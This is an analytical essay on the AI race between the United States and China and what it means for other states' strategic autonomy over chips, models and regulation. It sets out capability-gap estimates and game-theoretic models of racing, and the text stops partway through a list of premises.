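# The AI race and states' strategic autonomy

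## What strategic autonomy means for AI

Strategic autonomy is a state's capacity to decide and act on its own priorities without unacceptable losses, alone or with partners it chooses. The term comes from defence policy. Governments now apply it to artificial intelligence too, because a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable general-purpose systems (frontier AI), and a similarly small group of firms and countries supplies what those systems run on. These companies and their governments are also in an AI race, in which each speeds up its work because it hopes to overtake a rival or fears being overtaken. The race affects both a state's technical choice (the chips, data centres, cloud, models and design approach for the AI it builds or uses) and its governance choice (its laws, oversight, safety requirements and permitted uses).

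### The AI stack and who controls it

When a tax office uses a chatbot to answer letters, the chatbot is an application. It passes each letter to a model, the model runs on chips in a data centre, and the data centre draws power from the grid. These layers make up the AI stack.

Energy is the layer that most states still run largely for themselves, and China has an advantage in it because it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, but Qian, a research scholar at the AI-policy institute GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that it cannot replace the advanced chips and memory China lacks.

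Chips are the most concentrated layer. Nvidia, an American company that designs chips but does not manufacture them, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The often-cited figure of 92% for TSMC's share of the most advanced chips, which Späth (2026) repeats in *The Great AI Game*, comes from a 2021 study. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes nearly all of these machines, and its machines contain American parts. Earlier in the supply chain, China dominates the refining of rare earths, with a share that Späth puts at about 90%.

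Chinese chipmakers are far from replacing these suppliers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by a research institute, puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

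Most data centres are in the United States. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 ended up there and about 10% in China, including what China makes itself. An earlier Epoch AI count, of large chip clusters as of May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%; Späth adds around 5% for the European Union. The two counts cover different things, so the lower Chinese figure in the newer one does not show a decline. Companies' share of AI supercomputing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power. A government such as Brazil's or Poland's that wants computing power therefore has to bargain with these companies as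 well as with the US government.

The developer of a closed AI model runs it on its own servers and sells access, which it can cut off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Private companies own all frontier models of both kinds, and Späth counts only one model from outside the United States and China, made by the French company Mistral.

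Applications are the easiest layer to enter, but they inherit any dependence in the layers below them. According to Späth, the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which helped planners pick over 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026, relies on software from Palantir and on Anthropic's Claude. The United States has the most complete stack, but it still borrows from abroad. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the American coding tool Cursor built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one.

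### Where the competition stood in late 2026

One party's lead over another is the time the follower would need, at its present pace, to reach the leader's present capability. Nobody can observe this directly, so evaluators find the older American model that a new Chinese model matches and count the months since the American model's release. This count equals the lead only if the follower now advances as fast as the leader did.

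The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, has the most explicit method for comparing models. CAISI (2026) assigns each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Since every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were more than ten times as high. DeepSeek's model scored about the same as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

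DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. In a mathematics competition, DeepSeek's model scored 97% against 100% for GPT-5.5, but on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 44% against 78%. CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, which counts in its favour. The Decoder suspected CAISI of a political agenda. It also disputed CAISI's finding that the gap was widening, because the independent Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant gap.

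Other evaluators make different comparisons. Epoch AI compares Chinese and American models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and separately compares open-weight and closed models on the same index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a newer Chinese model. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) of how far Chinese open-weight models trail closed frontier models. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a comparison by Bloomberg Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported another Epoch AI estimate.

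| Source | Period or date | Comparison | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | since 2023 | best Chinese and best US models | Capabilities Index | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | since January 2026 | best open-weight and best closed models | Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | benchmarks in five fields, some private | about 8 months |
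| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier US models | overall; cyber alone | about 6 months; about 4 months |
| UK AISI, in NDTV | July 2026 | Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models | level of performance | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 for most of 2025) |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in Mint | October 2026 | leading Chinese and US models | LiveBench scores | 3% of the score |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | general capability | 6 to 7 months |

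Most of the figures in months are between four and eight. The 3% is a difference in points, 81.1 against 83.4, and cannot be used to work out how long the follower needs to catch up. "Open-weight" and "Chinese" are also different categories, though they overlap heavily because China has published the strongest open models of 2026.

A model that leads on one task can trail on another. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a front-end coding test, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That month, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks.

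By late November the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware reported Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. Part of the difference comes from a recent change in how the index works. Tom's Hardware also pointed to tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and to new defences against distillation, the training of one model on another's output. The nine-month figure in its headline is a projection that assumes those defences hold.

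States other than the United States and China barely appear in these comparisons. Späth argues that these states are in a different position, because they can get good enough AI without building a frontier model, and that they should concentrate on whom they depend on and on what terms. Whether he is right depends on how one defines autonomy.

### Where the idea comes from

Charles de Gaulle told French officers in November 1959 that the defence of France had to be French, and the French nuclear force followed. France's 1994 defence white paper used the term *autonomie stratégique*, which French doctrine has usually divided into the ability to assess a situation for oneself, to decide, and to act. This autonomy never excluded allies, and France stayed in the Atlantic alliance even during the decades it kept its forces out of the joint command.

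The European Union then adopted the idea. At Saint-Malo in December 1998, the British and French governments declared that the Union needed "the capacity for autonomous action, backed up by credible military forces". In December 2013, the European Council said that a stronger European defence industry would bring "strategic autonomy" and the ability to act with partners. The EU's foreign and defence ministers combined these aims in November 2016, saying the Union should act autonomously "when and where necessary and with partners wherever possible". The European Commission's 2021 trade review extended the term beyond defence as "open strategic autonomy", and the Cloud and AI Development Act applies the same thinking to computing.

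India's pursuit of strategic autonomy has a different origin. In a September 1946 broadcast, Jawaharlal Nehru promised to keep India away from the power politics of opposed blocs. Later governments still sought autonomy, but by dealing with all sides rather than standing apart. In a June 2018 speech in Singapore, Narendra Modi called India's partnership with Russia a measure of its strategic autonomy and also praised its partnership with the United States.

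The French texts stress deciding and acting, the European ones add partners, and Indian practice centres on having several partners, none of which can dictate India's choices. The definition used here includes all of this, along with a condition that the official texts mostly leave unstated, "at a cost it can bear". The condition is needed because a state can do almost anything if it does not matter what it has to give up.

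### What strategic autonomy is not

Sovereignty is a legal status that Luxembourg has as fully as China does, whereas autonomy comes in degrees. Writers on AI blur the difference by using "AI sovereignty" to mean control over the technology. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) distinguishes a strong form, with every part of the stack at home, from a weak form that leaves some control to trusted allies. *Generative AI-Making and State-Making* (Wang, 2025) defines sovereign AI as a nation's capacity to develop AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and commercial ecosystem. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring it by the share of a nation's computing power that is its own and the share of its frontier models that is its own.

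These definitions describe self-sufficiency, which a state can have without autonomy, and vice versa. Suppose one state has a single unit of computing power, which is domestic, and another has two domestic units and rents eighteen more from four different countries. The first state scores 1 on the fraction Clancy and Naugle propose, and the second scores 0.1. Yet the second state can do far more, and it could lose any one of its suppliers and carry on. Clancy and Naugle reasonably worry that a nation flying from borrowed aircraft carriers may one day find that the owner wants them back, but their fraction doesn't account for how many other suppliers the nation has.

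Self-sufficiency is also expensive, and pursuing it can limit a state's choices. Since late 2025 China has required its chipmakers to use at least 50% domestic equipment when they add capacity. The rule protects them against the next American embargo, but until then it keeps them from buying the best machine on the market. Japan has put over $16 billion of public money into one chip start-up, Rapidus, and would still need ASML's machines even if the venture succeeds. Späth concludes that no state outside the United States and China can secure every layer, whatever it spends. The United States does not seem to have secured every layer either, since it relies on TSMC and ASML.

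Power over others is also different from autonomy, because a state may have little freedom in how it uses that power. Chipmakers everywhere need machines from the Dutch company ASML to make advanced chips. But when the United States wanted ASML to stop selling certain machines to China, it threatened to withhold the American parts, and the Dutch government refused the export licences.

To have strategic autonomy in the sense meant here, a state needs the ability to act as well as freedom from interference. A poor country with an unreliable grid may be unable to train a language model even though nobody forbids it. Frazier notes that AI systems serve speakers of Thai or Punjabi markedly worse than English speakers because English dominates the training data, and this can continue without any foreign government doing anything.

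### A test with three questions

Three questions can serve as a working test of a state's autonomy over a given choice. How many workable options does the state have? How difficult or expensive is it to switch between them? Can another government remove one of them?

An option is workable if it does the job well enough and the state can afford it. Two options count as separate against a given threat only if that threat wouldn't remove both. For example, if six cloud companies all rent out Nvidia chips under American export law, a state can switch between them when one raises its prices, but the US government could restrict access to all six at once.

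Switching suppliers takes money and time, and may leave the state unable to do some things in the meantime. A state is locked in when these burdens have become too great for it to reverse an earlier choice. Ease of switching is the part of the test that a government can most easily improve without building anything. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) accepts that Europe will go on depending on foreign cloud services and chips, and recommends stricter procurement terms, open software and interoperable systems, all of which make it easier to leave a supplier.

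Let *O* be the set of workable options, *R(g)* the options that a foreign government *g* could take away, *c(x)* the cost of moving from the present arrangement to option *x*, and *B* the highest cost the state can bear. The state can withstand *g* if, after *R(g)* is removed, *O* still contains at least one *x* with *c(x)* ≤ *B*. This is only a minimum, because a state with a single option that nobody can take away meets it but has nothing to choose between, so the number of options also matters. Governments also act together. The MATCH Act, which American lawmakers proposed in May 2026, would require allies to follow Washington's export controls on chip technology. Under such a law, *g* would have to stand for the whole group, and options in different countries that look independent would disappear together.

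How much technical choice a state has varies from layer to layer. A middle power, meaning a state with real resources that does not lead at the frontier, such as India or Canada, has essentially one source of advanced chips in quantity. The American diffusion rule of January 2025 showed how easily that source can be cut off. According to Frazier, the rule gave 18 countries nearly free access, capped access for most of the world, and shut out about 25 adversaries. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, but the legal power behind it remains.

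At the model layer, the same middle power can choose among closed American models, Mistral's models, and several open-weight models. No foreign government can recall weights that a state has already copied. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it and running it on servers CAISI controlled, without connecting to the developer's service. Beijing could still stop the next version. An overall verdict on a country's "AI autonomy" would be misleading because it would average a weak position in chips with a fairly strong one in models.

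For governance choice, a state's options are the laws and forms of oversight it could both pass and enforce. Another government can rarely remove one of these options, since no foreign parliament can repeal an Indian statute, but it can make the consequences of choosing it worse. Chatham House notes that an American executive order of February 2025 called fines on US companies "extortion", and that several of those companies held back products from Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Rivals can also make the consequences worse unintentionally, by moving faster.

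Enforcement depends partly on technical choice. A regulator can examine the inner workings of an open-weight model, whereas it can examine a closed model on foreign servers only as far as the supplier permits. But CAISI warns that anyone who runs an open-weight model can bypass its safeguards, and a state that relies on such models cannot count on the developer to enforce limits on their use. More technical choice can therefore leave the regulator with one less means of enforcement.

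### Three hard cases

Some states train their own models on imported chips. France is roughly in this position with Mistral, and so in large part is China. Such a state doesn't depend on others for the model itself, and it has wide choice in how to govern it because the developer is subject to its courts and must admit inspectors. It does depend on others for chips. A supplier's government can block future deliveries but cannot take back chips already delivered, so the damage comes slowly. World AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, a stock of chips that stops growing falls to less than a third of its former share of the world total after one year and less than a tenth after two. Switching suppliers is possible but expensive. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's platform to Huawei's, while Zhipu, the developer of the GLM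 models, has reportedly delayed releases because it lacks advanced chips. A state cut off from new chips can keep using what it has for years, but it loses its autonomy at the frontier much sooner.

A state that rents the best foreign model but can replace it quickly does rather well on the three questions, even though it owns nothing and would score zero on a measure of domestic shares. It has several suppliers to choose from, switching takes a month, and if one government cuts it off, it can fall back on an open-weight model that trails the best closed ones by about four months. Späth considers that gap negligible for most of what a state would want to do.

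However, a state can switch models within a month only if it has computing power that the same foreign government cannot switch off, staff who have practised the switch, and data in a format that both models can use. A ministry that has never rehearsed the switch does not know whether it would take a month or a year. If many countries lose access together, they will all look for spare servers at once. Good open-weight models may also become scarce, because their supply depends on a few companies, and Alibaba offers its latest large model, Qwen 4, only as a closed service. As for governance, a state cannot inspect a model it rents, but it can ask for a lot in the contract if it is able to leave within a month. Under these conditions, a state that rents its model may have more technical autonomy than one that trains its own, which few advocates of sovereign AI would expect.

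The remaining case is a state that owns its whole AI stack but is afraid to regulate it in case it falls behind. No state fits exactly, but the United States comes closest. It has many options that no foreign government can remove. Congress could pass a licensing law next month, for example. But NDTV reported that David Sacks, an AI adviser at the White House, took the release of Kimi K3 as evidence that the country could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it felt free to slow down, and nobody gave her a clear answer.

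Whether this state lacks autonomy depends on whether its fear is accurate. If a rival really would overtake it and use the advantage against it, regulating may do the state more harm than it can bear, so it has little choice in how it governs AI even though it writes its own laws. Political scientists would call this a security dilemma. If the fear is exaggerated, the state has autonomy but fails to use it. Qian argues that the American fear is exaggerated, because Chinese models have stayed months behind and China lacks the chips to turn its electricity, data and talent into a lead during a pause. Wang's study of four countries gives some support to the idea that perceived rivalry drives much of what states do. It finds that governments put more effort into building state capacity for AI when their elites perceive the rivalry as sharper.

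Every law has drawbacks, and a government does not lose its autonomy just because it finds one inconvenient. A drawback counts as a loss of autonomy only if other states' conduct imposes it and the government could not remove it by acting alone. Even then, someone has to judge whether it is serious enough to qualify.

### Two claims

Much of the argument about the AI race combines two claims. The first is that racing to keep up or get ahead reduces a state's autonomy by leaving it with fewer technical and governance choices. The second is that slowing down is infeasible because a state's rivals may keep their pace.

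Whether the AI race reduces states' autonomy and whether states can stop racing are separate questions. Racing might cost states much of their freedom of choice even if they could stop, by agreement or alone. It might also be impossible to stop but leave their autonomy intact, or even increase it, if states that fall behind have to take orders from others. Evidence that racing narrows a state's choices therefore does not show that the state cannot stop. Nor would a workable slowdown necessarily leave any particular state freer.

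## What makes AI competition a race

People call several kinds of competition over AI a "race". Being first is worth a great deal in some and very little in others. A government that misjudges which kind it is in may therefore give up freedom of choice for a lead that brings little benefit.

### Four kinds of race

In an arms race, states build up their forces because each fears the other's. The first to get a new weapon has an advantage until its rival catches up. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945 and lost its monopoly when the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but the competition in nuclear weapons continued for decades.

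A patent race has one prize, so losing by a day can be as bad as losing by ten years. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876, and Bell got the patent. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models AI competition in roughly this way. It assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. The other country still gets a smaller payoff because it can adopt the technology later.

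The first firm in a market keeps its advantage only if something stops customers from leaving, as when people use a social network because their friends do. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) finds few such effects in AI. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google.

Countries also compete to spread a technology through their economies. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the United States, although it did not lead in the science, overtook Britain around 1900 because its engineers put new machinery to use across many industries. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may be focusing on this kind of competition while the United States focuses on frontier models. Competition to spread AI is not an AI race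 in the sense used here, because a country can do well in it without speeding up AI development.

### Arms races and the security dilemma

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, devised the best-known model of an arms race. Let *x* and *y* be two countries' yearly military spending. Then:

change in *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

change in *y* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

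Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's spending, and *a* and *b* measure how much the burden of its own spending holds it back. The constants *g* and *h* stand for ambitions and grievances that would make a country arm even if its rival had no weapons. When *g* and *h* are positive, spending levels off if *ab* is greater than *kl* and grows without limit if *kl* is greater.

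Suppose two identical countries each spend 50 billion dollars, with *a* = 0.5 and *g* = 30. If *k* is 0.2, each adds 10 billion in the first year in response to its rival's spending and 30 billion for its own reasons, and cuts 25 billion because of the burden of its own spending. If *k* is 0.6, each adds 30 billion in response to its rival instead of 10 billion.

| Year | Spending of each country, weak reaction (*k* = 0.2) | Spending of each country, strong reaction (*k* = 0.6) |
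|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 65 | 85 |
| 2 | 76 | 124 |
| 5 | 92 | 264 |
| 10 | 99 | 608 |

Spending levels off at 100 billion with the weak reaction but never levels off with the strong one. Richardson did not think this was inevitable. He wrote that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

The model is useful for AI because it separates two reasons for spending. A company that builds a data centre because it expects customers adds to *g*, and would build it even without a Chinese rival. Only spending that responds to a rival belongs under *k*, so AI investment could rise sharply without an arms race.

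The clearest chain of action and reaction so far is in chipmaking. Späth reports that China stockpiled older lithography machines before export controls could cover them, and that the United States responded by claiming authority over foreign products with no obvious American content. Former ASML engineers then reverse-engineered the company's most advanced machine in a Shenzhen laboratory, though it was unclear in June 2026 whether their version fully worked. The United States has since extended its restrictions to spare parts and individual components.

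The countries in Richardson's model react mechanically. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, asked why sensible governments would end up in the same position. In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), he argued that a state that only wants to be safe may still buy weapons that frighten its neighbour, because the neighbour can't be sure what they are for. This security dilemma is less severe if defending is easier than attacking, or if states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If both are true, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone, but if neither is, even peaceful states have reason to arm quickly.

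*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays that differ on how far AI meets these conditions. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI systems often work identically, so an inspector would have to look deep into a state's secrets to tell them apart. James Fearon is more hopeful about defence, arguing that AGI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. The defender can use decoys, vary its movements at random and keep its controls off the network, and the attacker could never test its plan. Jervis treated secure nuclear forces as equivalent to an advantage for defence, since nobody gains by attacking a country that can still destroy them. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power can fall behind in AI for a while without risking its survival. But it may not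 believe this, and Karl Mueller warns that a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could itself provoke an attack.

Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies in the long period when neither side knows what the other has, and suggests that a faster and more open race might shorten it. Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous because it makes companies cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but racing gives both sides reasons to keep secrets.

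A build-up can also be the right decision. Charles Glaser argued in "When Are Arms Races Dangerous?" (2004) that wars may follow arms races because states armed in response to a danger that already existed. In his account, arming makes sense if it leaves the state better able to defend itself even after its rival responds. Arming is a mistake if the rival's response cancels the gain, or if the build-up convinces a rival with limited aims that it faces an aggressor. The American security case for racing therefore depends partly on how quickly China can copy or match each advance.

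### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

People who argue that nobody can slow down usually treat AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two suspects are questioned separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept silent than if both betrayed. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each would rather hunt the stag, but only if the other does too.

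Abraham and colleagues derive both games from a single model. Two countries each develop AGI either carefully or fast. The winner receives *A* and the loser *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one goes fast, the careful country wins with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either goes fast, both lose *c* because of the added risk of disaster. The tables below use *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, and each cell gives the row country's payoff first.

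Prisoner's dilemma (*c* = 1):

| | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Fast** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Stag hunt (*c* = 4):

| | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **Fast** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

When *c* is 1, a country gets 7 rather than 6 by going fast against a careful rival, and 5 rather than 3 against a fast one, so each country goes fast whatever it expects the other to do. When *c* is 4, a country gets 4 rather than 6 by going fast against a careful rival, so it would go fast only because it distrusts the other. The game changes where *c* equals (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the value of the extra chance of winning that a country gains by going fast, which is 2 with these numbers.

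The two games also need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a completely trustworthy promise from Beijing would not slow Washington down, so an agreement would need penalties large enough to change the payoffs. In the stag hunt, each side will be careful if it is confident enough that the other will be. A country does better by being careful if it puts the chance that its rival will be careful above (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*, which is 50% in the second table and would be 20% if *c* were 10. But two distrustful countries in a stag hunt behave exactly like two countries in a prisoner's dilemma, so the fact that both are racing doesn't show which game they are in.

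*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, considers a complete stop instead of a careful pace. If nobody builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), nobody gains or loses. A country that builds it alone gains *W* if it keeps control and loses *D* if it doesn't, so it is tempted to break a pause only when the chance of losing control is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as keeping it is good, and 50% if the two are equal.

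How bad it would be to lose to the rival affects how much trust a pause requires, but it does not affect this threshold, because a country that breaks a pause while its rival keeps it cannot lose to that rival. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the gap between winning and losing matters from the start, because two careful countries still compete for the prize.

The answer depends on *W*. A reader of the essay commented that a leader who expects superintelligence to prevent ageing might value winning almost as much as avoiding disaster. The author replied that government leaders are not yet considering life extension in these decisions.

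*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the rivals are equal. It sets the chance of catastrophe at 15% if a state races and varies how much harm the catastrophe would do. If the harm is great enough, both states pause. If the harm is small and the two states are nearly level, both race. For some values in between, the states are in a stag hunt. For others, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and has a good chance of winning anyway, while the follower races because the pause gives it an opening. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its co-authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

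All these models depend on how leaders perceive the risks. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfectly controlled AI, which suggests that he sees a prisoner's dilemma. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, puts the chance of disaster at 10% or more. If he also thinks disaster would be at least ten times as bad as winning would be good, he is in a stag hunt. The balance may change as development continues. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends his models to risks that accumulate and concludes that these could create conditions for cooperation.

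### Is AI a race at all?

The case for calling AI competition a race rests heavily on military power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue others even while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could find its rivals' submarines and mobile launchers or shoot down their missiles, leaving those rivals at its mercy.

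The wars of 2026 provide evidence of large military advantages from AI, but these came from using it, not from reaching some level of it first. According to Späth, American forces using the Maven system struck 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. In tests, a cell of 20 people using Maven matched the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. Ukraine has no frontier model of its own, yet in April 2026 its army captured an enemy position using only unmanned systems. None of these advantages is close to a strategic monopoly, which would have to be effective even against a nuclear power.

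A better reason to think that timing matters is that AI systems could speed up the work of improving AI, allowing a small lead to grow. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that coding agents' current role in AI engineering may be an early stage of this speedup. Arbel and Tokson, however, expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power, and say a follower will catch up soon after its own systems begin to improve themselves.

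Their reply understates how much a delay matters when progress accelerates. If a follower stays six months behind while AI progresses ten times as fast, those six months contain five years of progress at the old rate. The gaps of roughly four to eight months that evaluators found in 2026 show that feedback has not yet allowed the leaders to pull far ahead, but gaps of that length would be compatible with a very large advantage later on.

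American leaders often talk as if winning the AI race would decide everything. Donald Trump, for example, has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such statements show what leaders believe, or what they want others to believe, but their decisions don't always match. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States is not consistently racing. A government convinced that coming second meant subjugation would be unlikely to let its rival buy chips that could help it catch up.

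Rendall and colleagues also see no obvious public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. This is only weak evidence that it isn't trying, because its government has no need to announce its plans. Späth notes that China has reportedly restricted foreign travel by people who work on advanced AI. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a path to superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment, although he speaks for a company, not the government.

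Critics of the race description say that AI competition has no finish line. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but Arbel and Tokson argue that the United States could end the AI competition only by conquering China, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission. This is a good argument against treating AI as a patent race, but not against treating it as an arms race, since Richardson's model of arms races has no finish line either.

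Nor does a missing finish line remove every reason to hurry. In a longer version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the two countries collect returns in each round until AGI arrives. When the rival is careful, a country earns *S* by being careful too and *F* by going fast. If *p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, both countries can keep to a careful pace as long as

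((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *S* − *F*.

As *p* approaches 1, the left side shrinks towards zero and only the returns along the way matter. If fast developers earn more in the meantime, as is quite likely for companies that sell AI, they will keep going fast even when the prize is remote.

Arbel and Tokson's claim that knowledge leaks to followers is more convincing. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said little about how the model worked. But competitors learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek published its own reasoning model four months later. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Such leaks raise *B* towards *A*, which weakens the incentive to go fast.

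Some knowledge leaks much more slowly. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in advanced lithography and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories and on skills that nobody has fully written down. Frontier AI needs chips made with that lithography. Companies can also stop some leaks, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about attempts to copy their models.

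Späth describes the contest between the United States and China as "first-past-the-post" but thinks, reasonably, that other states need not join it. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle similarly says that talk of an arms race harms middle powers by making their own interest in AI look like choosing sides.

Späth's description of the two leaders is less convincing. He asserts that being second grows into a lasting disadvantage, but his examples don't show it. He also says that open models catch up with closed ones within three to six months. If so, China benefits as much as anyone, and coming second should do it little harm unless a few months turn out to be decisive.

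### Whether race talk fulfils itself

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race was under way, partly because it might start one. According to Computer Weekly, Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, repeats the warning in a 2026 collection of Cambridge essays, calling the arms-race description "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Arbel and Tokson explain how this might happen. Each country sees the other's investment as hostile and invests in response, which gives the other fresh evidence of a race.

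Whether this can happen depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, both countries go fast whatever they expect of each other, so talk about the rival's intentions makes no difference. In a stag hunt, such talk can change what a country does. With the payoffs in the second table, a country that is 60% confident that its rival will be careful will be careful too, but speeches that reduce its confidence to 40% will make it go fast. Talk can also make the prize look larger, and leaders may then believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma when they aren't.

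Showing that talk of a race caused one requires evidence that the rival was not already racing, that the talk changed its behaviour, and that the change would not have happened anyway. This is hard even with good records. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 long-range missile launchers. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The belief in a Soviet lead was false and a real race followed, but the Soviet Union's retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 may also have motivated its build-up.

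For AI, convincing evidence would include Chinese planning documents that cite American talk of a race as a reason for new spending. It would also help to find that Chinese spending rose after American speeches and not merely after new models or export controls. So far the evidence mostly concerns whether China was racing to begin with. Rendall and colleagues argue that China is not visibly racing to superintelligence, and quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people and organisations associated with the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped make the original warning, so he is hardly an independent source.

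The best-documented Chinese reaction is in chipmaking, where China is responding to US export controls. American officials have cited the race to justify those controls, so talk of a race may have contributed to the reaction indirectly. But the controls would have threatened Chinese chipmakers whatever Washington called the competition.

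## How racing narrows the choice of technical architecture

A state can lose technical choice even if no foreign government takes an option away. It may be in too much of a hurry to try more than one design, and find later that the others have become too expensive. The argument that an AI race has this effect rests on four premises:

1. A rival's pace sets a deadline.
2. Under a deadline, a state adopts whichever design is already ahead.
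3. Adoption makes that design cheaper and its alternatives comparatively dearer.
4. By the time the deadline has passed, the alternatives are gone.

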